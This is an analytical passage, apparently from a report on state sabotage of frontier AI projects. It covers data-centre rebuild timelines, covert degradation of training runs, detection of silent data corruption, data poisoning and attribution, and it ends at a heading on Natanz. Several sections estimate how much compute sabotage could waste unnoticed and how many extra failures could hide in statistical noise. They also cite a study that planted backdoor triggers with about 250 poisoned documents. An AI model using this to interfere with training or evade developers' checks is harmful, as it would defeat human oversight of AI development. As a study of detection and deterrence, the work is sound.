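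The factory had an 8-megawatt electricity supply, but the local utility expected the cluster to draw up to 150 megawatts. *The Factory That Changed Everything* reports that xAI built a substation in 97 days for $24 million, and that the regional power authority did not approve the 150 megawatts until 7 November 2024, two months after the cluster had started. Mobile gas turbines made up the shortfall. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that utilities had told xAI a conventional supply would take years.

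*The Factory That Changed Everything* starts its timeline in December 2023, when Phoenix LLC bought the factory. The cluster took about nine months from that date, although Epoch AI found no construction in the first four. It was small, with about 139 megawatts of IT power, or perhaps 195 megawatts in total. The 122 days show, at most, how fast a developer can fit out an existing building with about 200 megawatts.

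xAI repeated the method on a larger scale at Colossus 2. It used a warehouse of about a million square feet, built in 2023, and bought the site of an old Duke Energy power plant just across the state line in Mississippi. Work began on 28 February 2025. By 8 September, xAI had installed 121 chillers, enough for 200 megawatts, and the first 110,000 GB200 processors were running by about 19 October. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives six months for the first 200 megawatts, which matches the chillers better than the computers. It also suggested that a gigawatt was possible three months later. Colossus 2 actually got there eight months after its first cluster started.

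Cleanview counted about 59 mobile turbines at the Mississippi site in May 2026, with a combined capacity of 1.3 gigawatts. Colossus 2 had no grid power. The NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and two environmental law groups had sued in April, alleging that xAI was running turbines without the necessary permits. xAI replied that its data centres could not function without the turbines. A government that wanted a fast rebuild could probably remove that legal obstacle, but it would still have to obtain the turbines.

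### Whether larger projects take longer

Epoch AI argues that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in a developer's stock of computing power. A developer can make small additions by renting or buying chips, but an investment of several billion dollars requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years. For larger expansions, the developer may have to wait for a new power plant or chip factory.

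The longer waits matter because investors don't know how profitable AI will be. Epoch AI expects them to pay for one expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. If each expansion takes longer than the last, these decisions come less often and growth slows. At the time of the analysis, OpenAI's computing stock was worth more than $15 billion and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would have been built around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it around 2035. It also says that money and political will might shorten the waits, and that each tenfold increase in scale could add only about four months.

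The two Colossus sites fit the original estimate well. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in four months, and Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million in 15 months, so an elevenfold increase took 11 months longer. But two projects by one company are weak evidence, and a wider comparison suggests that the building method matters more than size. Colossus 2, New Carlisle and the two Fairwater sites all opened with 278,000 to 446,000 H100-equivalents, yet their first phases took 8, 16, 30 and 33 months.

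Satellite data on smaller projects are also evidence that larger data centres don't take longer to build. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) examined 138 American projects due to come online in 2025. The median build time was five months shorter than in its earlier data, and large projects finished about as quickly as small ones. SynMax sells construction forecasts, so it has an interest in telling customers that their old models are wrong. The projects in the sample also averaged only about 65 megawatts, so they are a poor test of how long gigawatt campuses take.

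Epoch AI found that the size of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that gives a tenfold increase in less than two years. This growth had not slowed by the middle of 2026. Developers kept up the pace partly by starting new sites before they had seen the returns from old ones. For example, crews began clearing land for Colossus 2 eleven days after Colossus 1 reached 200,000 GPUs.

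Growth may be about to slow. Continuing the same trend from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 would give about 5.6 million by mid-November 2027, but Epoch AI expects the largest site to have about 3.5 million by then. That is a forecast, and all five forecasts for 2026 were too optimistic. The completions so far support only a narrower version of Epoch AI's argument about investment, which is that the first part of a gigawatt site can open quickly and the rest takes roughly another year.

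### Rebuilding after an attack

Nobody has had to rebuild any of these campuses, so any estimate of how long it would take has to rely on comparisons. A developer that rebuilds on the same land may save the months it originally spent finding and buying the land and planning the campus. It may also keep its permits and its contract for grid power, which is especially valuable where Cleanview reports waits of more than five years for a new connection. Even an old industrial connection can be useful. OpenAI's Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, reuses the substation of a Foxconn plant, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

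The designs would survive too, and crews may already be working on another part of the campus, but neither seems to speed up construction much. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene took roughly 16 months from land clearing to operation, about as long as Building 1, even though the builders had a finished design and experienced crews. At New Carlisle, the first 16 buildings took another 22 months after their foundations were visible. Epoch AI assumes the next 14 buildings there will take just as long and allows two years for nine more at Fairwater Wisconsin.

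Several tasks come up only after an attack. Workers have to remove rubble, damaged batteries and spilled fuel, and perhaps unexploded weapons. Engineers must test any foundations and steel they hope to keep, while investigators may want the wreckage left alone. If the new design has more turbines or a different layout, the old permits may not cover it. Local politics can also change, as in Lordstown, which has banned future data centres.

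Raising the money to rebuild could take longer than clearing the site. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, including $12 billion for construction and the rest for servers and networks. Property insurance commonly excludes acts of war, so a payout might depend on who carried out the attack, which a covert attacker would try to hide. Lenders would want to know what would prevent another attack. A government could guarantee the loans and provide air defences, but a private developer without such help might decide not to rebuild there.

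Amazon's damaged data centres in the Gulf are only a partial comparison, because the company had to repair sites rather than replace whole campuses. Even those repairs could take nearly half a year.

The estimates below assume that chips and electrical equipment arrive on time. The first row includes a guess of one to three months for clearing debris and investigation. None of the estimates includes a long dispute over money or a second attack.

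| Approach | First chips running | Full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild conventionally on the old site | About 1½ years | 2 years or slightly more |
| Convert an empty industrial building, with mobile turbines | About 8 months | About 15 months |
| Start again on new land | 2–3½ years | About 3 years or more |

The middle row is the timeline of Colossus 2, whose builder was exceptionally fast and found a suitable warehouse next to a suitable power site. Rebuilding in tents on the old site might be nearly as fast if the grid connection survived.

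A developer with several campuses under construction can recover faster by sending its replacement chips to whichever one is nearest completion. OpenAI had seven Stargate sites under way in the United States in April 2026, and Epoch AI expects one of them, in Shackelford County, Texas, to open with about 310,000 H100-equivalents in January 2027. Using a site like that could save a year or more of construction, but it would take capacity from the later models planned for it.

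## Whether training can be degraded without anyone noticing

A developer knows at once when it has lost its chips, power transformers or buildings. Covert degradation, the second rung of the ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, would leave these working but slow the training run or make the resulting model worse. The strong form of the claim is that the run looks healthy until it ends, and only then does the developer find that the whole run was wasted.

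Covert sabotage must do enough damage to make the finished model disappointing without the people watching the run noticing before then. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such damage would be easy to hide because runs are non-deterministic (the same program can give different results each time) and their outcomes are hard to predict even without bugs. Engineers now have evidence on both points.

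A saboteur could interfere with the training data, the code, the arithmetic or the hardware. Any such interference can make the model worse only by changing its weights, and a developer can test the model at any time. Most of the evidence comes from accidents, especially silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong result without raising an error.

### Why training tolerates some errors

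At each training step, the software calculates a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change each weight. A large run averages gradients from thousands of chips, so an error on one chip has little effect on the result. Later steps also partly correct a bad step, because each new gradient is calculated from the model's current weights.

Random errors tend to cancel out. If 10,000 errors push the weights in unrelated directions, their combined effect is only about 100 times that of one error, because it grows with the square root of their number, whereas errors that all push the same way would have 10,000 times the effect. A single enormous error can also ruin a run by turning numbers into meaningless values that spread from chip to chip.

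Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tested this on real faulty machines. They obtained 15 that had failed a cloud company's tests, paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Healthy machines always gave exactly the same results, so any difference came from the fault. On the worst machine, the error in a single step was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. During pretraining, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, was nearly identical on every machine, even though the errors made the faulty machines' weights drift steadily away from the healthy machines' weights. On most of the faulty machines, the weights drifted at a similar rate whether the machine made many errors or few.

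Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the one trained on a healthy machine. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training examples had been reordered. But on one faulty machine, the loss jumped near the end of a task, and the model scored zero instead of 91%. When the loss jumped earlier in training, the model recovered.

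In a much larger experiment with simulated faults, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026) worked out how defects inside an Nvidia H100 would corrupt its results, then reproduced those errors on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 training runs of two small models. Depending on the format used to store numbers, 57% to 76% of the runs ended within 1% of the normal score, which is about the variation among fault-free runs. For the smaller model, 17% to 42% of runs crashed, and 0.5% to 11% finished with a measurably worse model.

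Those last runs are the closest to what a saboteur would want. In some of them, no alarm went off but the loss settled above its normal level, which the researchers could tell by comparison with fault-free runs. In others, the loss looked normal too, but the models scored lower on two language tests. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found that an error's first effect is a poor guide to its final effect. Some errors caused a large jump in the loss that then faded, while others barely changed it at first but did more lasting damage.

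One faulty GPU has far more influence in a cluster of 16 than in a cluster of 16,000. But a saboteur might be able to tamper with many GPUs, or introduce errors that don't cancel out. The experiments show that training survives a good deal of random noise, so a saboteur would have to do something more systematic, which would give the developer more to find.

### How developers find faulty chips

Silent corruption is common enough on large clusters that developers have built tools to catch it. In *Gemini* (2023), its first report on the Gemini models, Google expected it to affect training every week or two. Its engineers looked for it with deterministic replay, which repeats a calculation with the same inputs and checks for a different answer, and by testing idle and standby machines.

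On Google's earlier runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat every step it might have spoiled. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums, short codes calculated from each chip's intermediate results. *Gemini 2.5* reports that this identified faulty chips within a few minutes. The software repeated about 0.25% of all steps and found real hardware corruption in 6% of those, or about one in every 6,700 training steps.

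This method finds only faults that make a step look suspicious. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a ByteDance system that checks calculations during normal training. Training already does some calculations twice to save memory, and AEGIS compares the two results. It ran for 35 million GPU-hours, the equivalent of 10,000 GPUs for nearly five months, and found 18 incidents, or about one every eight days on a cluster of that size. Only three had caused a visible failure. The checks slowed training by 0.86%.

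Testing chips before a run misses many faults. On eight faulty machines, the manufacturer's diagnostics found two, while AEGIS found all eight. This comparison somewhat understates how well the diagnostics work, because ByteDance had already removed machines that failed such tests. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic tests at ByteDance missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Many of these GPUs failed only on particular calculations with particular inputs, and some did so very rarely. In one case, engineers ran the same training ten times from a single checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two runs, was normal in the next two, and jumped again in several later runs at different steps.

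Replay works properly only if training is deterministic, meaning that healthy chips always produce identical results from the same inputs. ByteDance found that making training deterministic slowed it by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. If a developer does the necessary engineering, randomness would therefore hide much less sabotage than Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

Finding a fault quickly also limits the harm. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights and found that recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked harmful was an effective remedy.

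### Errors that every machine repeats

Engineers can detect a faulty chip because its results differ from those of healthy chips or from its own earlier results. If someone altered the training software, every chip could make the same mistake every time, and rerunning the computation would not reveal it. Nuclear weapons research provides a precedent for this kind of sabotage.

SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware, with core components from 2005, that altered the results of high-precision calculation software. It spread across networks so that every computer in a facility would produce the same wrong answers. Symantec's *Fast16* says it targeted simulations of nuclear detonations. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the malware waited until the simulated chain reaction was about to begin, then showed engineers a false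 pressure reading so that the test seemed to have failed. Iran was the likely target. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes it as almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States.

This is good evidence that a state has tried to corrupt valuable computations secretly. The malware escaped public notice for about 21 years, although its victims may have realised sooner that something was wrong. But AI training would be a harder target, because an AI developer can test a half-trained model whenever it likes, while the engineers couldn't easily check a simulated detonation against a real one.

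Training software also changes more often than the simulation software that fast16 targeted. Symantec found that fast16 had code tailored to up to ten versions of that software, which suggests that the attackers had to keep up with its updates. In ByteDance's sparse run, engineers stopped about once a day to change code or data. An attacker would have to keep the interference working through such changes, and each one would give an engineer another chance to find it.

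To catch an error that every machine repeats, the developer needs to compare the run with something the attacker hasn't touched. It could repeat a few training steps with a clean copy of the software or on a different type of chip, allowing for small rounding differences. It can also test the model itself.

### Tests of the model

The simplest check is to watch the loss, but this can miss a lot. Zheng and colleagues altered 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or 10%. The loss differed from that of a normal run by less than 5% at first, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Sudden jumps are easy to spot on a loss curve, but it is much harder to tell that a model is learning slightly too slowly. Developers therefore combine several checks.

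| Check | What the developer compares | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | The current loss with earlier values | Slow damage without a sudden jump |
| Repeated computation | Two results for the same calculation | An error that occurs identically both times |
| Prediction from smaller runs | The actual loss with the loss expected for that much computing power | Damage smaller than the prediction error, or damage that also affected the smaller runs |
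| Tests of intermediate checkpoints | Scores in areas such as mathematics and coding with expected scores | Small losses of ability, and abilities outside the tests |
| Comparison with earlier models | The new model with an older one at a similar stage | A shortfall that engineers blame on a change in design |

Tests of ability have random error because they contain a limited number of questions. If a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. The difference between two such models' scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. Averaging 20 independent tests of that size lowers this threshold to about 1 point. A developer can therefore detect a fairly small general decline by using many tests, but may miss a small decline in a single skill.

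Reinforcement learning needs somewhat different checks, because a rising score during training isn't enough to show that the model is improving if someone has interfered with the scoring. The developer also needs to test the model on separate tasks, preferably with software and machines that the training team doesn't control.

### How much damage could hide in the prediction error

Before a large run, a developer can train a series of smaller models and fit a curve, called a scaling law, that predicts the loss of the large one. Assume that the curve has the form

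L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the final loss, C is effective compute, and E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. The values of A and α come from the smaller runs. Let R = A × C^(−α), the part of the loss that more compute could reduce.

Now suppose that interference wastes a share w of the compute, so the finished model is only as good as one trained with (1 − w)C. The loss rises by

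ΔL = R × [(1 − w)^(−α) − 1]

The damage shows when this increase is larger than the prediction error, δ. Solving for w gives the largest share of compute that could disappear unnoticed:

w = 1 − (1 + δ/R)^(−1/α)

The table uses illustrative values of α = 0.15 and R = 0.2. The last column gives the wasted compute in days of a 90-day run.

| Prediction error | Largest loss of effective compute that could hide | Equivalent in a 90-day run |
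|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 1.7% | 1.5 days |
| 0.005 | 15% | 14 days |
| 0.01 | 28% | 25 days |
| 0.02 | 47% | 42 days |

The first row corresponds to the difference in final loss that Xia and colleagues found between repeated fault-free runs. A developer could get that precision only by repeating the run, and nobody would repeat a frontier run just to check it. The third row is a more realistic benchmark. Tyagi and colleagues found that perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, varied by up to 1% between fault-free runs. A 1% change in perplexity is a change of about 0.01 in the loss.

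If the developer predicts the training loss with an error of 0.01, sabotage could waste more than a quarter of the effective compute without being noticed. That is enough to support a modest version of the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues, but not the idea that a whole run could easily come to nothing unnoticed. Wasting 90% of the compute would raise the loss by about 0.08, eight times the prediction error. The developer could see this during the run by comparing the loss with a predicted curve.

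The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If R were 0.1 instead of 0.2, an error of 0.01 would hide the waste of 47% of the compute. The prediction itself could also be wrong. If the smaller runs used to make it had run on the same altered software, their losses would be too high as well, and the damaged large model might match the prediction perfectly. The developer would then have to notice that all its new models were worse than its older ones.

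### Poisoned data

Data poisoning can mean either planting a particular behaviour in a model or making the model worse in general. Some discussions of sabotage treat evidence about the first as evidence about the second.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The models produced gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites this result and concludes that contaminating a rival's training data is a low-cost method of sabotage.

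That is reasonable if the aim is to plant a behaviour. The trigger phrase is rare, so hardly anything else in the training data teaches the model to respond to it differently, and adding more ordinary text doesn't weaken the effect much. General ability, by contrast, comes from the whole training set, and 250 documents of 2,000 tokens each would make up one forty-millionth of a 20-trillion-token set. If useless text merely wastes the computing power spent on it, a saboteur would need to insert about 2 trillion tokens to waste 10% of the run. The amount needed grows with the size of the run, and that much text would be much harder to hide from the people who filter and sample the data.

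The experiment is mild evidence that a saboteur can't easily damage a model's general performance, since the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. A saboteur could choose a common trigger to affect more of the model's work, but the developer's ordinary tests would then be more likely to set it off.

A planted behaviour could still delay a project. A developer that found one might not trust the model with sensitive work until it had removed the behaviour and searched for others. It might retrain from an earlier checkpoint, or from the beginning if the poisoned documents had been in the data from the start. This loss of trust could cause a long delay even if the behaviour had not made the model less capable.

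### Faults that people found late

Ordinary bugs show how well these checks work when nobody is trying to hide anything. In 2025 the AI company Hugging Face was training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. The loss was falling normally, but after about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, tests showed that the model was doing worse than expected, given how a smaller predecessor had done at the same stage. Engineers traced the problem to a bug that gave several GPUs the same random starting numbers, and they restarted the run from scratch.

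Anthropic took weeks to diagnose three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and affected 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour, but engineers didn't fix it until 4 September. Anthropic said its tests had not captured the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The bugs were in the systems that serve finished models, so Anthropic didn't have to repeat any training. They show that a leading developer can miss intermittent damage for weeks, even when many people are using the model.

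AEGIS also caught a software bug at ByteDance by accident. The training software had read invalid data and overwritten part of the memory, so the two copies of a calculation no longer matched.

In October 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said the incident had not affected its commercial models and that reports of damage involving more than 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated. An anonymous open letter alleged that the interference had gone on for two months and wasted nearly three months of colleagues' work. ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

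If the letter is right, someone with legitimate access disrupted research for about as long as some frontier runs last. But research experiments are easier to disrupt unnoticed than frontier runs, because they often fail anyway and fewer people watch each one. So the case is stronger evidence that insiders can do damage than that foreign hackers could ruin a closely watched run.

### How much time hidden damage costs

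Suppose interference begins on day 20 of a 90-day run and tests reveal it on day 34. If the developer has a sound checkpoint from day 20, it has to repeat 14 days of training. It also needs time to find the cause and confirm that the checkpoint is sound.

Finding a fault can take more computing power than repeating the lost training. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a hardware fault visibly changes the loss only once in 1,000 replays, retraining takes about 1.5% of the computing power of a full run, while finding the faulty GPU with standard replay methods takes 29%. For a fault that shows once in 10,000 replays, the search would use nearly three times as much computing power as the full run. ByteDance's newer system has reduced diagnosis from days to under an hour, and training can resume as soon as engineers have removed the suspect group of machines. These figures are for broken chips,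 and an intruder's changes to the software might take much longer to find.

If nobody noticed the sabotage until the end, the developer could lose three weeks to three months of training time for a single stage, as much as if an attack had destroyed every checkpoint. A saboteur who only slowed the run down would cause less delay. Developers know how fast their chips should work, so a large slowdown would attract attention. A 5% slowdown would add less than five days to a 90-day run.

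The delay could be longer if the developer noticed the damage but misunderstood its cause. The engineers misled by fast16 may have changed a sound design. An AI developer that blamed a disappointing model on its training method might abandon a good idea, leave the real fault in place and spoil the next run too. Small experiments are more vulnerable to this mistake than large runs, because researchers run many of them and expect most new ideas to fail. Repeating the important experiments on separate machines with a clean copy of the code would reduce the risk at little cost.

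## Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

A government deciding whether to retaliate for a failed training run wants to know whether someone caused the failure on purpose, and who. The developer's routine diagnosis may provide little evidence of intent, because its engineers are looking for the machine or line of code to replace. Developers have also become good at getting runs going again, often without learning what went wrong.

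### How engineers look for the cause

Engineers usually start looking for the cause of a failure in the logs, the messages that programs and machines record as they work. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 428 failed training jobs, which used 941 accelerators on average, on a large cloud company's platform. Engineers needed the logs to diagnose 89.9% of the failures, and the logs contained no useful clue in the other 10.1%.

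Logs can also point to the wrong machine. If one machine gets stuck loading data, a healthy machine may report an error because it has waited too long for the other's results. Kokolis and colleagues therefore work by elimination, using overlapping health checks to rule out the user's code, the system software or the hardware. They still could not identify the cause of many hardware failures on Meta's research clusters.

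According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance's software runs the chip maker's diagnostics when the logs don't identify the fault. It then tests the connections inside each machine and between neighbouring machines. If everything passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the run. If the run fails again, it goes back to an earlier version of the training code. As a last resort, it replays the training on small groups of machines.

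The replay can find one bad machine in two rounds. For example, with 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the software first splits them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the fault appears in the group of machines 12 to 15. It then regroups all 24 by their remainder after division by six, and the fault appears in the group of machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Machine 13 is the only one in both faulty groups, so it is the bad machine.

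These steps often leave the cause unknown. In 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, restarting alone resolved 22.7% of failures, which left the engineers with no broken part to examine. The same symptom can also have different causes. In one month, ByteDance's large jobs had 62 failures in which a program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use. Users' code caused 41 and the infrastructure caused 21.

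To learn whether anyone intended a fault, investigators also need the code history, which shows who changed each line and when, and the staff access records, which show which accounts logged in and what they opened or altered. An intruder using a stolen account leaves records that point to an innocent employee. An intruder with enough privileges may change the records, so a careful developer keeps a copy that its training staff can't edit. Even accurate records don't prove intent, because an employee who wrote a harmful line may have made a mistake.

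Such mistakes are common. *TTrace* (2025) reproduced 11 silent bugs from the history of two widely used training libraries and found three new ones, which Nvidia confirmed. In some of the bugs, the software skipped a step that adds up results from several chips, so each chip continued with only part of the sum. *torchtest2* (2026) examined 18 real silent errors and found that tests on the model itself could not reach 15 of them, which were in places such as data loading, compilers and communication between chips. A deliberate change there could look much like an ordinary bug.

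### How long diagnosis takes

| Fault | Time to diagnose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Failure with a clear error message | About 1 minute to detect, 2–15 minutes to locate | Wan and colleagues |
| Frozen run, diagnosed by hand | Over 1½ hours | Wan and colleagues |
| GPU producing silent errors | Over 8 hours | Wan and colleagues |
| Defective GPU cores that froze a test of the model | Several days | Wan and colleagues |
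| 428 failures on a cloud platform | 34.7 hours on average, over 24 hours for 41.9% | Jiang and colleagues |

The cloud platform's average is high partly because users normally tried to fix a problem themselves before reporting it. The failures also date from 2023 and early 2024, before some of the newer tools.

Some faults appear only at full scale. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a 504-GPU cluster where a storage bottleneck slowed jobs on about 60 machines but had not shown up in tests on two to four machines. Five organisations had to pool their monitoring data to explain the slowdown.

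ByteDance resumes training before it knows what caused a failure. When a test of its model froze, it removed six suspect machines, resumed training and spent several days testing them in the background. It can do this when it suspects the hardware. If engineers suspect the code or somebody's account, they can't be sure that a restarted run is safe, so the investigation itself may delay the project.

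These times are for finding a broken part or bad code, and proving intent may take longer. The intern whom ByteDance dismissed in August 2024 had allegedly tampered with code in June and July, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

### How many extra failures could hide

Llama 3's pretraining had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If failures happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The count would then typically vary by about √419, or 20, between such runs. If a saboteur caused 40 extra crashes that looked like ordinary ones, they would raise the count by only two standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a count that far above average about once in 40 runs.

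Those 40 interruptions would also cause little delay, about 11 hours in total. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports more than 90% effective training time, so all 466 planned and unplanned interruptions together took less than 5.4 days, or at most 17 minutes each on average.

Real failures are less evenly spread. On the 504-GPU cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a job. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on a simulator of cluster reliability, distinguishes random failures from systematic ones, which keep happening on the same servers. It reports that systematic failures are becoming more common during normal operation. A driver bug can also raise the failure rate across a whole cluster for weeks.

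Clustering gives a saboteur more room. If failures came in batches of nine, the standard deviation of the count would be three times as large, or about 61. The saboteur could then add about 120 interruptions before reaching two standard deviations. In general, for N ordinary interruptions that each cost a time t, and a spread c times as large as independent failures would give, the delay that could hide within two standard deviations is

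hidden delay = 2 × c × √N × t

The last row of the table applies this to a 54-day run with recovery as fast as in *Gemini 2.5*, assuming three interruptions an hour that each delay the run by 30 seconds.

| Case | Ordinary interruptions | Extra interruptions that could hide | Time lost to each | Hidden delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, independent failures | 419 | About 40 | 17 minutes | 11 hours |
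| Llama 3, spread three times as large | 419 | About 120 | 17 minutes | 34 hours |
| Faster recovery, spread three times as large | 3,888 | About 370 | 30 seconds | 3 hours |

More crashes can hide in a run that fails more often, but fast recovery more than makes up for this.

The total count is also a crude test. Meta sorted Llama 3's interruptions by cause and found only seven unexplained timeouts and six cases of silent data corruption, so 40 more of either would be obvious. Even 40 more faulty GPUs would be over three standard deviations above the usual 148 if failures were independent. To stay hidden, the extra failures would have to match the usual mix of causes. Engineers might also become suspicious if many of the GPUs they removed passed later tests, although those tests miss some real faults.

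### Why long delays attract attention

A saboteur would have had to cause about 860 crashes, tripling the failure rate, to delay Llama 3's training by ten days at 17 minutes per crash. A few long stoppages could cause the same delay, but Meta's staff rarely had to intervene by hand, so they would have looked closely at each one. Sabotage can therefore pass for ordinary crashes only if the delay is short, because a long delay gives engineers a reason to investigate.

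Covert degradation may avoid this trade-off because it can do damage continuously without interrupting the run. Under the assumptions used earlier, it could waste the equivalent of about 25 days of a 90-day run unnoticed, compared with a day and a half for clustered crashes.

A saboteur could also slow the run. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat affected the GPUs. A constant 1% slowdown might go unnoticed amid that variation, but it would add only about half a day to 54 days of training.

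Slow machines can cause much larger losses. *From Detection to Recovery* cites a finding by Wu and colleagues that slow components affected 59% of large jobs on clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, with an average delay of about 35%. Operators of the 504-GPU cluster noticed slow machines only by comparing the speeds of different training sessions. A leading developer with better monitoring would probably notice a loss that large, but would have to rule out several innocent explanations.

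The trade-off still applies, in a weaker form, to covert degradation, since a model that loses more ability falls further below its predicted performance. Altered software may also give stronger evidence of intent than a crash, because any mismatch between the program running on the cluster and the developer's approved source code needs an explanation. Engineers may find it much harder to prove that a colleague planted a bug in code that passed the normal review.

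### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good test for sabotage will mostly flag ordinary failures if sabotage is rare. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that false alarms are the main limit on software that watches computers for intruders. Let p be the share of failures that are deliberate, d the share of deliberate failures that the test flags, and f the share of ordinary failures that it flags by mistake. The probability that a flagged failure is deliberate is

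dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

ByteDance's platform identified about 44,000 failures in three months across all its language-model training jobs. Suppose that ten had been deliberate, and that a test flagged 90% of deliberate failures and 1% of ordinary ones. It would have flagged nine of the deliberate failures and about 440 ordinary ones, which is roughly five false alarms a day. Only 2% of the alarms would have been real. For half of them to be real, the test would have to flag only about 1 in 5,000 ordinary failures.

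More evidence can quickly change the probability of sabotage. Suppose engineers investigate one of these alarms and find a clue that is 20 times as likely after sabotage as after an ordinary fault, perhaps an unexplained login just before the failure. That clue raises the probability from 2% to 29%, and a second clue of the same strength raises it to 89% if the two are independent.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common sabotage is. If a hostile state had caused 1,000 of the 44,000 failures, the same test would have flagged 900 attacks and about 430 ordinary failures, so roughly two-thirds of the alarms would have been real.

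False alarms do little harm when they are quick to check. Most of Google's alarms about silent data corruption were false, but each required repeating only one training step. Wrongly accusing an employee or a foreign government of sabotage could do far more damage.

### What doubt does to each side

A government that threatens retaliation to deter sabotage has to know whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* models a defender that has only unreliable evidence about who attacked it. An attacker that expects to be correctly identified half the time faces half the expected punishment it would face if identification were certain. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, which then become more aggressive too. In the model, better detection and fewer false alarms both strengthen deterrence.

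Doubt can also lead to a wrongful accusation, especially in a crisis. An ordinary rise in failures, like those on Meta's research cluster, could look like a rival's work if it came a week after the rival had made a threat. The developer might add to that impression by responding to the threat with more health checks. Kokolis and colleagues found that a new check tended to raise the apparent failure rate, because it exposed faults that had probably existed already. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney add that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, so even a confirmed attack might be blamed on the wrong state.

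Doubt about the cause of a failure is also a problem for the state threatening sabotage. If the state damages a run and the developer blames a bug, the run may be delayed, but the developer will fix the supposed bug and try again because it has no new reason to stop racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer whether or not anyone can trace the attack. They are right that a developer has less reason to start a run it expects to lose. But the risk will deter a developer from racing only if it believes that racing makes the loss more likely, and it won't learn that from sabotage it mistakes for bad luck. They also want early attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line, which can't work if the rival thinks it has a faulty driver.

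The attacker could privately claim responsibility and give details that only the saboteur would know. That would make its message clear without giving the public any proof, but it would also tell the target whom to retaliate against. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that coercive attackers must reveal interests they care about even if they stay anonymous, and that the victim can threaten those interests without knowing who attacked. This may be harder with AI, because several rivals, and even some worried allies, might want the same project to stop.

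## What sabotage achieved at Natanz

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run. The best record of what a long sabotage campaign can do comes from Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as an example. Attackers used malware, explosives and bombs there between 2007 and 2026. The malware broke about 1,000 machines, but the plant's output rose over the same period. Within a week of an attack in 2021, Iran was enriching uranium to a higher level than it ever had. Only the bombing of June 2025 seems to have stopped the plant for long.

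### How enrichment works

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need up to 5%, and a nuclear weapon normally uses about 90%. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, leaving the gas at the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One machine changes the mixture very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade. The simplest measure of a plant's output is kilograms a month, but this ignores how far the uranium has been enriched. Separative work units measure the effort of enrichment, which depends on both quantity and level. By that measure, enriching uranium to 60% takes nearly all the work needed to reach 90%.

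### What Stuxnet did

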